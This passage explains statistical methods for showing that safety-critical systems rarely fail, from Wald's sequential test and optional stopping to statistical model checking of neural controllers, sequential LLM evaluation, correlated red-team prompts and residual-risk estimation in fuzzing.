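The $3/n$ bound assumes that the engineers choose the number of drives before they start. Most testers would rather watch the results and stop once they have seen enough, but doing that without a suitable rule makes the bound invalid. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published such a rule, a test used after every observation to decide whether to continue. From 2002 on, computer scientists applied tests like Wald's to simulated runs of a system and called the method statistical model checking.

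### From simulated runs to a verdict

Statistical model checking decides whether a system meets a probabilistic specification by sampling runs and applying a statistical test. For the braking controller, it would go like this:

1. The engineers write the property in temporal logic. "For 60 seconds, the distance to the vehicle ahead stays above zero" becomes $G_{[0,60]}(d > 0)$, where $G$ means "at every moment in the interval" and $d$ is the distance.
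2. A simulator draws a speed, a starting distance and the lighting from the test distribution, and runs the controller for 60 seconds.
3. A monitor, which is a program that evaluates the formula on a recorded run, marks the run as a pass or a violation.
4. A statistical test turns the passes and violations into an estimate of the failure rate, or into a decision about whether the rate is below a threshold.

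The monitor has to reach a verdict on a finite recording, so *Dependability Analysis of Control Systems using SystemC and Statistical Model Checking* (2015) uses a logic in which every operator has a time bound. Without a bound, a collision would still refute "the car never collides", but no finite recording could confirm it.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) credits statistical model checking to Younes and Simmons (2002), who tested whether a probability reaches a threshold, and to Hérault and colleagues (2004), who estimated the probability itself. Ordinary probabilistic model checking computes that probability exactly by working through every state of a model, which becomes impossible when there are too many states. Statistical model checking simulates runs instead, and the simulator only has to keep track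 of the run in progress.

Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004) studied a "black-box" variant, in which the tester has a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot generate more, so the tester can't choose the error rates in advance. Someone who receives a supplier's log is in roughly this position. According to Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, Younes later showed that the 2004 solution was incorrect and proposed another.

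Legay and Delahaye warn that the method works only if everything that varies has a probability. If nobody can say how often the car ahead brakes suddenly, the simulator must still use some frequency, and the verdict holds only for that frequency.

### Estimating the failure rate to within a fixed error

In the estimation version, the engineers want the measured failure rate to lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Okamoto proved in 1959 that the chance of missing by $\varepsilon$ or more in $n$ independent runs is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. People also call this a Hoeffding or Chernoff bound. Setting it equal to $\delta$ gives

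$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $3.689/0.0002$, or 18,445 runs. *RECREG* (2026), which describes a method for blocking a reinforcement-learning agent's unsafe actions, applies the formula to paths sampled from a learned model of the agent's environment.

This method uses far more runs than necessary when failures are rare. If all 18,445 runs are clean, the estimate is 0 with an error of 0.01, so the engineers can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. The zero-failure bound from the same runs is $2.996/18{,}445$, or about 1 in 6,200, about 60 times lower. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 would take 1.84 million runs, but 2,995 clean runs are enough to claim a rate below 0.001 at 95% confidence.

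The formula requires so many runs because it must hold for every possible failure rate, including one half, where results vary the most. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a failure rate of one half and about 0.001 at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Budde and colleagues advise against using the formula to estimate probabilities and recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. This interval needs at most 9,701 runs for the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and with a fixed number of runs its error is much smaller when the rate is close to 0.

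The textbook normal interval errs in the opposite direction. Budde and colleagues tried it on a small model in which a rare path, taken about once in 1,000 runs, determines the average reward. With 500 runs, the 95% intervals contained the true average only about 39% of the time. The rare path is absent from $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%, of such samples, and the results in those samples are all identical, so the interval has zero width. An engineer who used this interval on a test record with no failures would conclude that the failure rate is exactly zero.

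### Wald's test, one run at a time

Often the engineers don't need an estimate, only a decision. Suppose they want to accept a controller that collides once in 2,000 drives and reject one that collides once in 1,000. After $n$ drives with $k$ collisions, the likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.001}{0.0005}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Each collision doubles the ratio $\Lambda$, and each clean drive lowers it by about 0.05%. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the engineers update $\Lambda$ after every drive. They accept the controller if $\Lambda$ falls to a lower threshold $B$, reject it if $\Lambda$ rises to an upper threshold $A$, and otherwise run another drive.

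The thresholds come from a short argument. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of rejecting the safe controller and $\beta$ the chance of accepting the unsafe one. Every record that ends in acceptance has $\Lambda \le B$, so it is at most $B$ times as probable for the unsafe controller as for the safe one. Adding up the probabilities of all such records gives

$$\beta \le B(1-\alpha).$$

Every record that ends in rejection has $\Lambda \ge A$, so the same sum gives $1-\beta \ge A\alpha$. Wald treated both as equalities and set

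$$B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}, \qquad A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

If both errors are 5%, then $B = 1/19$ and $A = 19$.

The ratio usually ends slightly beyond a threshold instead of exactly on it, so the true error rates differ a little from the chosen ones. With these thresholds, neither rate can exceed $0.05/0.95$, or 5.3%, and their sum cannot exceed 10%. Legay and Delahaye give an example with planned error rates of 20% and 10%. The guaranteed upper limits are 22.2% and 12.5%, but 10,000 simulated tests produced rates of about 17.5% and 8.2%. Their paper prints the test's two decisions the wrong way round, since a high ratio, as they define it, favours rejection.

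Each clean drive changes $\ln\Lambda$ by $\ln(0.999/0.9995) = -0.00050038$, so getting from 0 down to $\ln(1/19) = -2.944$ takes $2.944/0.00050038$, or 5,885 clean drives. A collision adds $\ln 2 = 0.693$, which takes about 1,385 more clean drives to cancel. Five collisions in the first 1,046 drives are enough for the engineers to reject the controller early.

Wald's approximations, which ignore the overshoot, give these averages:

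| True failure rate | Chance of acceptance | Average number of drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5,885 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 95% | 17,300 |
| 1 in 1,386 | 50% | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 13,700 |

A test with a fixed number of drives and the same two error rates would need about 31,400 drives and would accept up to 22 collisions. The sequential test needs fewer drives on average in every row, but it has no maximum length, and an unlucky series can run past 31,400.

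Wald's test requires 5,885 clean drives, although 2,995 are enough to establish a failure rate "below 1 in 1,000" at 95% confidence. The shorter test fails a controller at the first collision, so 78% of the time it would fail an acceptable controller whose failure rate is 1 in 2,000 ($1 - 0.9995^{2995}$). Wald's test needs more drives because it limits that error to about 5%. If the safe hypothesis is a failure rate of exactly zero, one collision ends the test in rejection and the clean-run requirement drops to 2,995.

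### The indifference region

The engineers set no limit on the chance of error for a controller with a rate between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this gap the indifference region, because either decision is supposed to be tolerable inside it. Some gap is unavoidable, because no finite number of drives could keep both error probabilities small if the test had to separate rates just below 0.001 from rates just above it.

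Narrowing the gap between the two failure rates makes the test much longer. When the test compares 0.0009 against 0.001, each clean drive changes $\ln\Lambda$ by only $-0.0001001$, so acceptance takes about 29,400 clean drives. Engineers therefore have to decide how good a system must be before rejecting it would count as a mistake. This choice affects the length of the test far more than the choice between 5% and 1% errors.

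Acceptance in this example shows that a controller with a rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have had only about a 5% chance of passing. It does not show that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. Published notation can make it unclear which error a quoted percentage limits. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) uses $\alpha$ to limit the chance of passing a bad system, while *Dynamic Verification of SystemC with Statistical Model Checking* (2014) uses it to limit the chance of failing a good one.

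### Stopping when the bound looks good

Suppose the engineers recompute the ordinary 95% bound after every drive, instead of using Wald's thresholds, and stop as soon as the bound falls to 1 in 1,000. With no collisions, they stop after 2,995 drives. With one, two, three or four collisions, they stop after about 4,740, 6,290, 7,750 or 9,150 drives, respectively.

Suppose these engineers' controller has a collision rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 drives, so the claim "below 1 in 1,000" is false. They have a 5% chance of making the claim at 2,995 drives. If they have seen a collision by then, they get another chance at 4,740 drives, which raises the total probability of a false claim to 7.6%. By 9,150 drives, it is about 11.9%. If they keep testing until they can make the claim, the probability approaches 100%, because the observed collision rate fluctuates and will eventually be low enough to satisfy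 the bound. Each bound would have been valid if they had chosen that number of drives in advance.

The same problem affects an ordinary p-value, which here is the probability of seeing so few collisions if the true rate were 1 in 1,000. Stopping when it first drops below 0.05 is the same rule. Wald's test avoids the problem because Wald derived its thresholds by adding up the probabilities of every record on which the engineers could stop, whatever its length.

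Specialist software makes this mistake too. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the statistical model checkers they knew of. Of ten tools that choose the number of runs to meet a precision set by the user, only two used a provably sound method, in both cases the inefficient Okamoto formula. Several others computed an interval after every run and stopped once it was narrow enough. This makes the stated confidence unreliable because the width of the interval is correlated with the observed average.

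Budde and colleagues suggest calculating the worst-case number of runs beforehand and evaluating the results once. Engineers can also use part of the allowed error for a rough first estimate, then calculate from it how many runs the second stage needs.

### Testing again after a repair

When critical software fails a test, engineers usually repair the fault and test again. Littlewood and Wright studied this cycle in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997), after one of them took part in discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence, where a demand is a set of sensor readings that requires a shutdown.

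Showing with 99% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes $\ln 0.01/\ln 0.999$, or 4,603 demands, if none fail. If the test allows one failure, it takes 6,636 demands. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then have a 1% chance of passing (0.13% for no failures plus 0.87% for exactly one).

A regulator will not license a reactor system with a known fault, so the fault must be fixed regardless of the statistics. The simplest policy is to treat the repaired system as new and require another 4,603 clean demands. This policy ignores the failure as well as the earlier clean demands, though ignoring the clean demands seems cautious. Littlewood and Wright point out that a system tested repeatedly this way will eventually pass, even if nobody repairs it. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands, it has a 1% chance of passing each attempt and a 63% chance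 of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

Their alternative uses the whole test history. They start from a uniform prior and calculate how many demands in total would make it 99% probable that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The totals are 4,602 with no failures, 6,635 with one, 8,402 with two and 10,041 with three. With this prior, each total is one demand lower than its classical counterpart. If the first failure comes on demand $s$, the repaired system must complete $6{,}635 - s$ further demands without failing.

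They also propose a stricter rule, which they prefer for critical systems because it concerns what the system will do next. It requires a probability of about 99.01% that the next 46 demands bring no failure. After $n$ clean demands, that probability under the uniform prior is $(n+1)/(n+47)$. Littlewood and Wright chose the required probability so that a first test without failures again takes 4,602 demands ($4{,}603/4{,}649$ is 99.01%). After one failure, however, the total rises to 9,229. The two rules compare as follows:

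| First failure on demand | Further clean demands, rule for the failure rate | Further clean demands, rule for the next 46 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the first rule, a late failure makes the second test shorter than the original. Under the second rule, a failure always makes the next test longer, which is probably closer to what a regulator would want. With the uniform prior, the probability that the next 1,000 demands are clean after 4,602 clean ones is only $4{,}603/5{,}603$, or 82%.

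The classical version of the first rule has the optional-stopping fault, although Littlewood and Wright do not discuss it. If a system's failure rate stays at exactly 1 in 1,000 through every repair, its chance of having passed is 1.0% after the first stage, 1.6% after the second, 2.0% after the third and 2.4% after the fourth. Starting the 4,603-demand test afresh each time would give 3.9% over four attempts, so carrying the history forward is better, but neither policy keeps the error at 1%. A Bayesian would reply that the posterior probability depends only on the numbers of demands and failures, which is correct if the uniform prior fairly describes what was known beforehand. But a regulator who wants to limit how often bad systems pass needs a different rule.

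The order of testing also matters. In the reactor tests it was convenient to run all demands of one type together, such as all the pipe breaks. The first failure in such a batch may not be the first in the random order, so the testers have to finish the whole planned set before applying the table. If exactly one of the 4,602 demands fails, they then run a second set of 2,033.

Littlewood and Wright assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is pessimistic when the repair succeeds, because the fault that caused the failure is gone, though a single fault can contribute very little to the total rate. The assumption is optimistic if the repair introduces a worse fault than the one it removed. They acknowledge this but do not model it.

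The second problem is much more serious for a network, because retraining can change the response to every image. The old version's clean drives are weak evidence about the new one, but its failures may still be evidence about the training process that produced both. A cautious rule would give no credit for the old clean drives and still keep the penalty for an early failure. In the reactor example, it would require the larger of 4,602 and $6{,}635 - s$ clean demands. A failure on demand 1,000 would require 5,635 clean demands. A failure on demand 4,000 would require the full 4,602, whereas Littlewood and Wright's first rule would require 2,635.

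### Applications to neural-network controllers

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes Deep Statistical Model Checking, a method by Gros and colleagues for networks that choose actions. At each step, the simulator passes the current state to the network and carries out the action the network chooses. The method requires a formal, executable model of everything around the network, but no analysis of the network's weights.

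The test problem was Racetrack, in which a car on a grid must reach a finishing line without hitting a wall. The network, which had two hidden layers of 64 units, chose among nine accelerations, each of which failed 20% of the time, as if the road were slippery. For every cell of the map, the researchers estimated the probability that a car starting there at rest would crash, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

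The formula would require 18,445 runs per cell. A tool called modes instead varied the number of runs, and needed the most for half-trained networks, whose runs mixed crashes and successes. Budde and colleagues report that the earlier default in modes was a sequential method by Chen that appears sound in practice but lacks a complete proof.

On the smallest track, the best network's crash probability was mostly below 0.1, but on two larger tracks it was above 0.5 over significant areas. The method also found a fault that was not visible in the training curve. On one track, 20,000 extra training episodes slightly raised the average return, but in an area near the start the probability of reaching the goal dropped below 0.25. An error of 0.01 is small enough for findings like these, but too large to show that a car crashes less than once in 10,000 runs.

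Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) used statistical model checking inside training in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. They trained networks to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor. Each candidate network had to pass a series of random simulated scenarios, with starting states drawn uniformly from a stated region. They added any violation to the training set, resumed training, and restarted verification from scratch. When a candidate passed, they enlarged the region and repeated the process.

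With the tolerated violation rate and the risk of error both set at 1%, the check requires at least $\ln 0.01/\ln 0.99$, or 459, clean scenarios. The proposed controllers had no violations in the final checks, whereas four kinds of conventionally trained controller had violation rates between 2.55% and 54.05%. The regions that passed were 6.14 times (cart) and 224.04 times (quadrotor) as large as regions certified by mathematical proof. However, the proof covers every starting state under its modelling assumptions, while the statistical check is compatible with a failure in 1 run out of 100.

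Curcio and colleagues restart the check after each repair, so they never count old scenarios as evidence for new weights. But each restart is also another chance for a bad controller to pass. If 20 successive candidates all had violation rates just above 1%, and each had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%.

One remedy is to divide the 1% risk among the attempts, for instance by giving attempt $i$ a risk of $0.01/2^i$. These risks add up to at most 1%, however many attempts there are. The first attempt then needs 528 clean scenarios and the tenth 1,148, because each halving of the risk adds only $\ln 2/0.01005$, or about 69 scenarios. For a simulator that can run thousands of scenarios, there seems to be little reason not to do this.

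Passing was also weak evidence of performance outside the tested region and simulator. Both quadrotor controllers from the first stage had passed when tested on the initial region, but neither completed its course in a more detailed simulator.

### Sequential tests for language models

Questioning a language model takes time and money, so evaluators are also tempted to stop early. Hsu and Shekhar address this with confidence sequences in their preliminary paper *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026). A confidence sequence is a range that the evaluator recomputes after every answer, with at most a set chance, say 5%, that it will ever exclude the true value. An ordinary confidence interval limits the chance of error only at a number of questions fixed beforehand.

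One of Hsu and Shekhar's two constructions works like a betting game. They use it for the share of correct answers, but it is easy to illustrate with harmful ones. Suppose a tester suspects that a model's harm rate is lower than 1 in 1,000. The tester starts with 1 unit and bets that each answer will be harmless, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000.

If the tester stakes everything each time, a harmless answer multiplies the money by $1/0.999$ and a harmful one wipes it out. The money grows twentyfold after 2,995 harmless answers. If the tester stakes half each time, a harmful answer only halves the money, but a harmless one multiplies it by just 1.0005, so twentyfold growth takes 5,987 harmless answers. Staking half gives the inverse of Wald's ratio for 0.001 against 0.0005.

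In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality). The tester can therefore check after every answer and reject "1 in 1,000" as soon as the money reaches 20 units. Running this test for every candidate rate and keeping the rates not yet rejected produces the confidence sequence.

No stopping rule can reduce the minimum number of clean tests needed to accept a model. Any rule that accepts after fewer than 2,995 clean answers will pass a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 more than 5% of the time. Sequential methods save effort mainly by ending tests of bad models early and by letting good models pass despite an isolated failure.

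Hsu and Shekhar also use the records of earlier models to choose the most informative questions, which raises the separate problem of adaptively chosen inputs. In some experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than their more elaborate selection rules. Their guarantee covers a model's average on one fixed set of questions, so a claim about users' questions needs a further argument.

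For a single prompt, sampling may not be necessary. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) presents a method that uses a model's own probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word) to compute exactly how likely its output is to violate a property. Statistics are needed only to combine the results for different inputs. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, and it is probably best suited to short outputs because the number of possible outputs grows very quickly with length.

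## What goes wrong when the tests depend on one another?

The $3/n$ bound comes from multiplying probabilities across tests, which is valid only if the result of one test does not change the probabilities for the next. Real test series often break this condition because testers write many inputs from one template or use a search algorithm that chooses each input based on earlier results. Shared templates reduce the evidence by an amount that a tester can roughly calculate, but with adaptive search, the number of tests may not correspond to any fixed amount of evidence.

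### Prompts from the same template

Suppose testers want to know how often a language model gives harmful answers. They write 400 templates, such as a role-play that ends in a dangerous request, and make 25 variants of each by changing the names and wording. None of the 10,000 prompts produces a harmful answer. If the tests were independent, the testers could claim a failure rate below 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. But a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the other 24 too.

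Statisticians describe this with the intra-cluster correlation $\rho$. It is 0 if two variants of a template are no more alike in their results than two unrelated prompts, and 1 if they always give the same result. For a template with $m$ variants and failure rate $p$, the variance of the number of failures is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$mp(1-p) + m(m-1)\rho\,p(1-p) = mp(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

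The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of tests by it gives the effective sample size. For $m = 25$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$. The effective sample size for the 10,000 prompts is therefore about 2,940, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 1,000.

Kaur calls this a first-order heuristic, because the design effect describes a variance, while a clean record depends on the probability of seeing no failures. A more careful calculation uses a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same $\rho$ and rare failures, 25 clean variants then count for about 12 independent prompts, compared with about 7 under the design effect. The bound for all 400 templates is then about 6 in 10,000. When failures are rare, no pattern of dependence with that correlation can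 make a clean template count for fewer independent prompts than the design effect implies, so the design effect is a reasonable default for a cautious tester.

Finding $\rho$ is the harder problem. Kaur wants every report to give either an estimate from the run or an upper limit, but a run without failures can't supply the estimate because every result is the same. The testers could borrow a value from an earlier model that did fail, or score the answers on a scale instead of as pass or fail. If they can't justify any value below 1, they should count each template as one trial. Four hundred templates without a failure give a bound of 1 in 134.

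Sampling several answers to one prompt creates the same clusters. According to Kaur, the model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts were flagged, with five responses sampled per prompt. The failure rate per prompt therefore has a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the failure rate per response cannot be calculated because the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

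### When nobody is sure that the tests are independent

An engineer who sees no obvious clusters to correct for may still be unsure whether the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, express that doubt as a probability and work out how it affects what an engineer can conclude from a test record with no failures.

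They use a model by Klotz with two unknowns. One is the failure rate $x$, and the other is $\lambda$, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability of $n$ clean tests is

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda = x$, a failure does not affect the next test, and the formula reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda = 1$, every test has the same result as the first, and the formula gives $1-x$ however large $n$ is. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. This could happen if the test cases were all much easier than real use, or if the collision detector was broken throughout the series.

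The method is again conservative Bayesian inference, so it reports the least confidence that fits the engineer's stated beliefs. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an engineer who is 75% sure, before testing, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim at most 1 in 10,000. Adding a 5% chance of positive dependence ($\lambda > x$) to their formula gives these confidences in the claim:

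| Clean tests | Certain of independence | 5% chance of positive dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90.4% |
| 100,000 | 99.996% | 84.7% |
| 500,000 | practically 100% | 9% |

Confidence that the system is acceptable peaks at about 90% and then falls as more clean tests come in. A good system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 independent tests. A slightly unacceptable system that gives the same result on every test would almost always pass them all. As the clean record grows, the second kind of system explains it better than the first, even though its starting probability was only 5%.

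In practice, half a million clean drives are not a good reason to conclude that the controller is probably bad, because that result assumes a worst case that puts the whole 5% at $\lambda = 1$. An engineer can rule out much of that worst case by running a deliberately faulty controller through the same tests and seeing the detector register its collisions. Without such a check, clean tests beyond about the first 35,000 gain nothing in this example.

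The decline stops if the engineer gives the system some chance of having no faults at all, because that possibility explains a clean record as well as the stuck system does. With a 70% chance of no faults and the same 5% doubt, confidence climbs towards a limit of $0.7/0.75$, or about 93%. Salako and Zhao apply this to simple nuclear protection systems, but not to software for autonomous vehicles. A single failure among successes also stops the decline. It is impossible if $\lambda = 1$, so it rules out the stuck system, and confidence can then grow towards certainty. A record with a few isolated failures can therefore support more confidence than a perfect one, though each failure also makes much more testing necessary.

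In the Klotz model, each test depends directly only on the one before it, and the failure rate stays constant, so the model doesn't describe a search that gets better at finding failures as it goes.

### Two gates

Suppose the braking controller causes a collision only when the network misses the car ahead, which happens in 1 scene in 1,000, and the speed and distance leave no time to recover, which happens in 1 drive in 1,000. A random tester causes a collision once in a million drives.

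An adaptive searcher does better. After about 1,000 drives it meets a scene in which the network misses the car. It then keeps that scene and varies only the speed and the distance, and 1 in 1,000 of these drives ends in a collision. The whole search takes 2,000 drives on average.

If both testers report 10,000 drives without a collision, the rule of three gives both a bound of 3 in 10,000, even though the random tester had a 99% chance of missing this flaw and the searcher had about a 0.05% chance ($11e^{-10}$). It is also unclear which rate the searcher's bound applies to. The failure rate on the test distribution stayed at 1 in a million throughout the search, but the chance that the searcher's next drive would end in a collision started at 1 in a million and rose a thousandfold when the searcher saved the scene.

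The bound $3/n$ can be badly wrong for the next drive. Suppose the first gate passes only 1 input in a million, and a searcher gets through it after a million clean drives. The bound is then 3 in a million, but the next drive has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, more than 300 times the bound. The clean drives are poor evidence about what lies behind the gate because none of them got through it.

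An optimiser can also make the opposite error. Suppose it spends 200 drives on widely scattered conditions, finds one where the car stops with 40 centimetres to spare, and spends the remaining 9,800 drives on tiny changes to that one. If collisions occur in a different region that makes up 1% of the test distribution, the chance of missing it is about $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. With 10,000 independent drives, the chance would be about $10^{-44}$. The 9,800 drives around one point are like the variants of one template, with $\rho$ close to 1.

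So the same clean count can greatly understate a search or greatly overstate it, and nothing in the count reveals which has happened.

### One campaign, one trial

Kaur proposes counting campaigns, where a campaign is one complete adaptive search. An expert who asks a language model a hundred questions, choosing each based on earlier answers, has run one trial, because the follow-up questions will tend to fail if the expert's first idea doesn't work on this model, and many will succeed if it does. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information.

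If each campaign counts as one trial, the trials measure the probability that a campaign finds a violation in this system. Suppose five campaigns of 100 questions each find nothing. The 95% upper bound on that probability is $1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%. Treating the 500 questions as separate trials would give 0.6%, but that figure doesn't limit the chance that the next campaign will find a violation. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 campaigns that find nothing.

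Campaigns can depend on one another too. If one team runs all 59 from the same list of tactics and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 58 \times 0.1 = 6.8$, so the 59 campaigns provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

A campaign of 10,000 questions is still worth more than one of ten because it is more likely to find harm, even though each counts as one trial. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign would find harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One null result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, for unsafe against acceptable. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to give the same ratio if the unsafe model did harm once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one half as often. The 90% and 10% are invented, and a real campaign needs measured values.

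### Testing as the discovery of species

Treating the campaign as a single trial ignores everything that happened during it. Software fuzzing researchers have tried to use that information, and they have also given the most detailed account of how choosing tests adaptively affects an estimate.

A blackbox fuzzer makes each input by randomly altering one of a fixed set of starting files, known as seeds, so every test comes from the same distribution. A greybox fuzzer also records code coverage, the parts of the program that each input runs. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds, so later tests depend on the results of earlier ones.

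*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist sampling insects in a rain forest. Each test input is an individual, and its species is, for example, the path it takes through the program. Common species turn up quickly and rare ones late or never. The residual risk is the probability that the next input triggers a bug. After a campaign that finds no bugs, this risk can't be higher than the discovery probability, the chance that the next input belongs to a species not yet seen, because a first bug always belongs to a new species.

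The standard estimate of the discovery probability comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on German naval codes in the Second World War. If $f_1$ species have turned up exactly once in $n$ tests, the estimate is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is because, if we remove one test from the record, its species is new to the others exactly when it appeared only in that test, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ tests. If species $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected value of $f_1/n$ is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, which is exactly the expected probability of finding a new species after $n-1$ tests.

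The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tries this on a simplified version of the wartime problem, in which operators pick three-letter keys with unequal probabilities from a book. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared once, so the estimated probability that the next message would use a new key was 802/2,000, or 0.401. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

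When inputs are independent and the bug detector is reliable, the rule of three bounds the residual risk directly, and usually more tightly than Good–Turing does. If a million inputs trigger no bugs and 40 paths appear exactly once, Good–Turing estimates a 40 in a million chance that the next input takes a new path, while the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in a million on the chance that it triggers a bug. Good–Turing is more useful for judging how much of the program's behaviour the tests haven't reached, and so whether to continue testing.

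### Why the estimates come out both too low and too high

Böhme tried the estimators on six open-source programs, running the greybox fuzzer AFL for a total of 8.2 months. The estimators' errors were fairly small and shrank as tests accumulated, even though AFL chooses its inputs adaptively.

Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing "systematically and substantially" understated the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that far. This can happen even if the error disappears in a long enough campaign, because engineers have to stop long before then.

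Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that each new seed changes the distribution of later inputs, so the probability of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign. Fuzzing researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias. In the narrow gate example, suppose that a million inputs have left ten paths that appeared once, and then one input passes the gate and becomes a seed. The Good–Turing estimate is now 11 in a million. If the fuzzer uses the new seed for half of its next inputs, and 1 in 1,000 of those passes the second gate, the chance that the next input triggers the bug is 1 in 2,000. That is about 45 times the estimate, which is an average over a million tests that had almost no chance of reaching the second gate.

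Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, a paper presented in April 2026, found an error in the other direction. They began with independent sampling and counted every stretch of code as a species, so that one input belongs to many species at once. In that case $f_1/n$ estimates the coverage rate, the expected number of new pieces of code per input, which can be far higher than the chance of finding anything new:

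$$\text{residual risk} \le \text{discovery probability} \le \text{coverage rate}.$$

In their made-up example, 99 runs leave four pieces of code that only one run has reached, so Good–Turing gives a probability of 0.04. The 100th run follows a path about 1,000 steps long through a rarely visited branch. That raises the number of such pieces to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. The run reached the new pieces together because each step leads to the next, but the estimator counts them as separate discoveries.

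An alternative estimator, adapted from a method by Ma and Chao, counts the runs that reach at least one piece of code that no other run reached. There are three of these, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who stopped at a chosen threshold would waste about seven times as much testing time with Good–Turing as with the alternative.

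The 2021 and 2026 findings are compatible because they concern different errors. A blackbox fuzzer samples from a fixed distribution, so only the clumping of code affects the estimate, making it too high. A greybox fuzzer also changes its distribution, and the old tests pull the estimate down. If clumping made an estimate seven times too high and the changing distribution made it 45 times too low, the result would be about six times too low. With other numbers, it could be too high or happen to be right. The 2021 result should worry a safety engineer more, because an underestimate leads someone to stop testing too soon, whereas an overestimate wastes computing time.

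Part of the difference depends on how the tester defines a species. If each input belongs to exactly one species, such as its complete path, the coverage rate equals the discovery probability, which removes that source of overestimation. The estimate would still tend to exceed the residual risk under independent sampling, because most new paths are harmless.

### Can the campaign's own record correct the bias?

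Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, try to remove the bias by shuffling the tests within a stretch of a greybox campaign, which makes them look like draws from a single average distribution. They estimate the coverage rate from the shuffled tests, repeat this for many other stretches, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the estimates against the logarithm of the campaign length. In four of five test programs, this predicted the later coverage rate with at most a tenth of the error of a standard method from ecology. The straight line is an observed regularity, though, and the prediction can still fail if there is a gate that the campaign has not yet passed.

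Adaptive bias may also fade on its own. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the number of new species a greybox fuzzer finds with its next input, minus the number a blackbox fuzzer finds at the same point. Böhme and colleagues argued that this difference shrinks over a campaign. Attanayake and colleagues think it could also level off or grow again, as the two gates would suggest, since opening each gate leads to a burst of discoveries.

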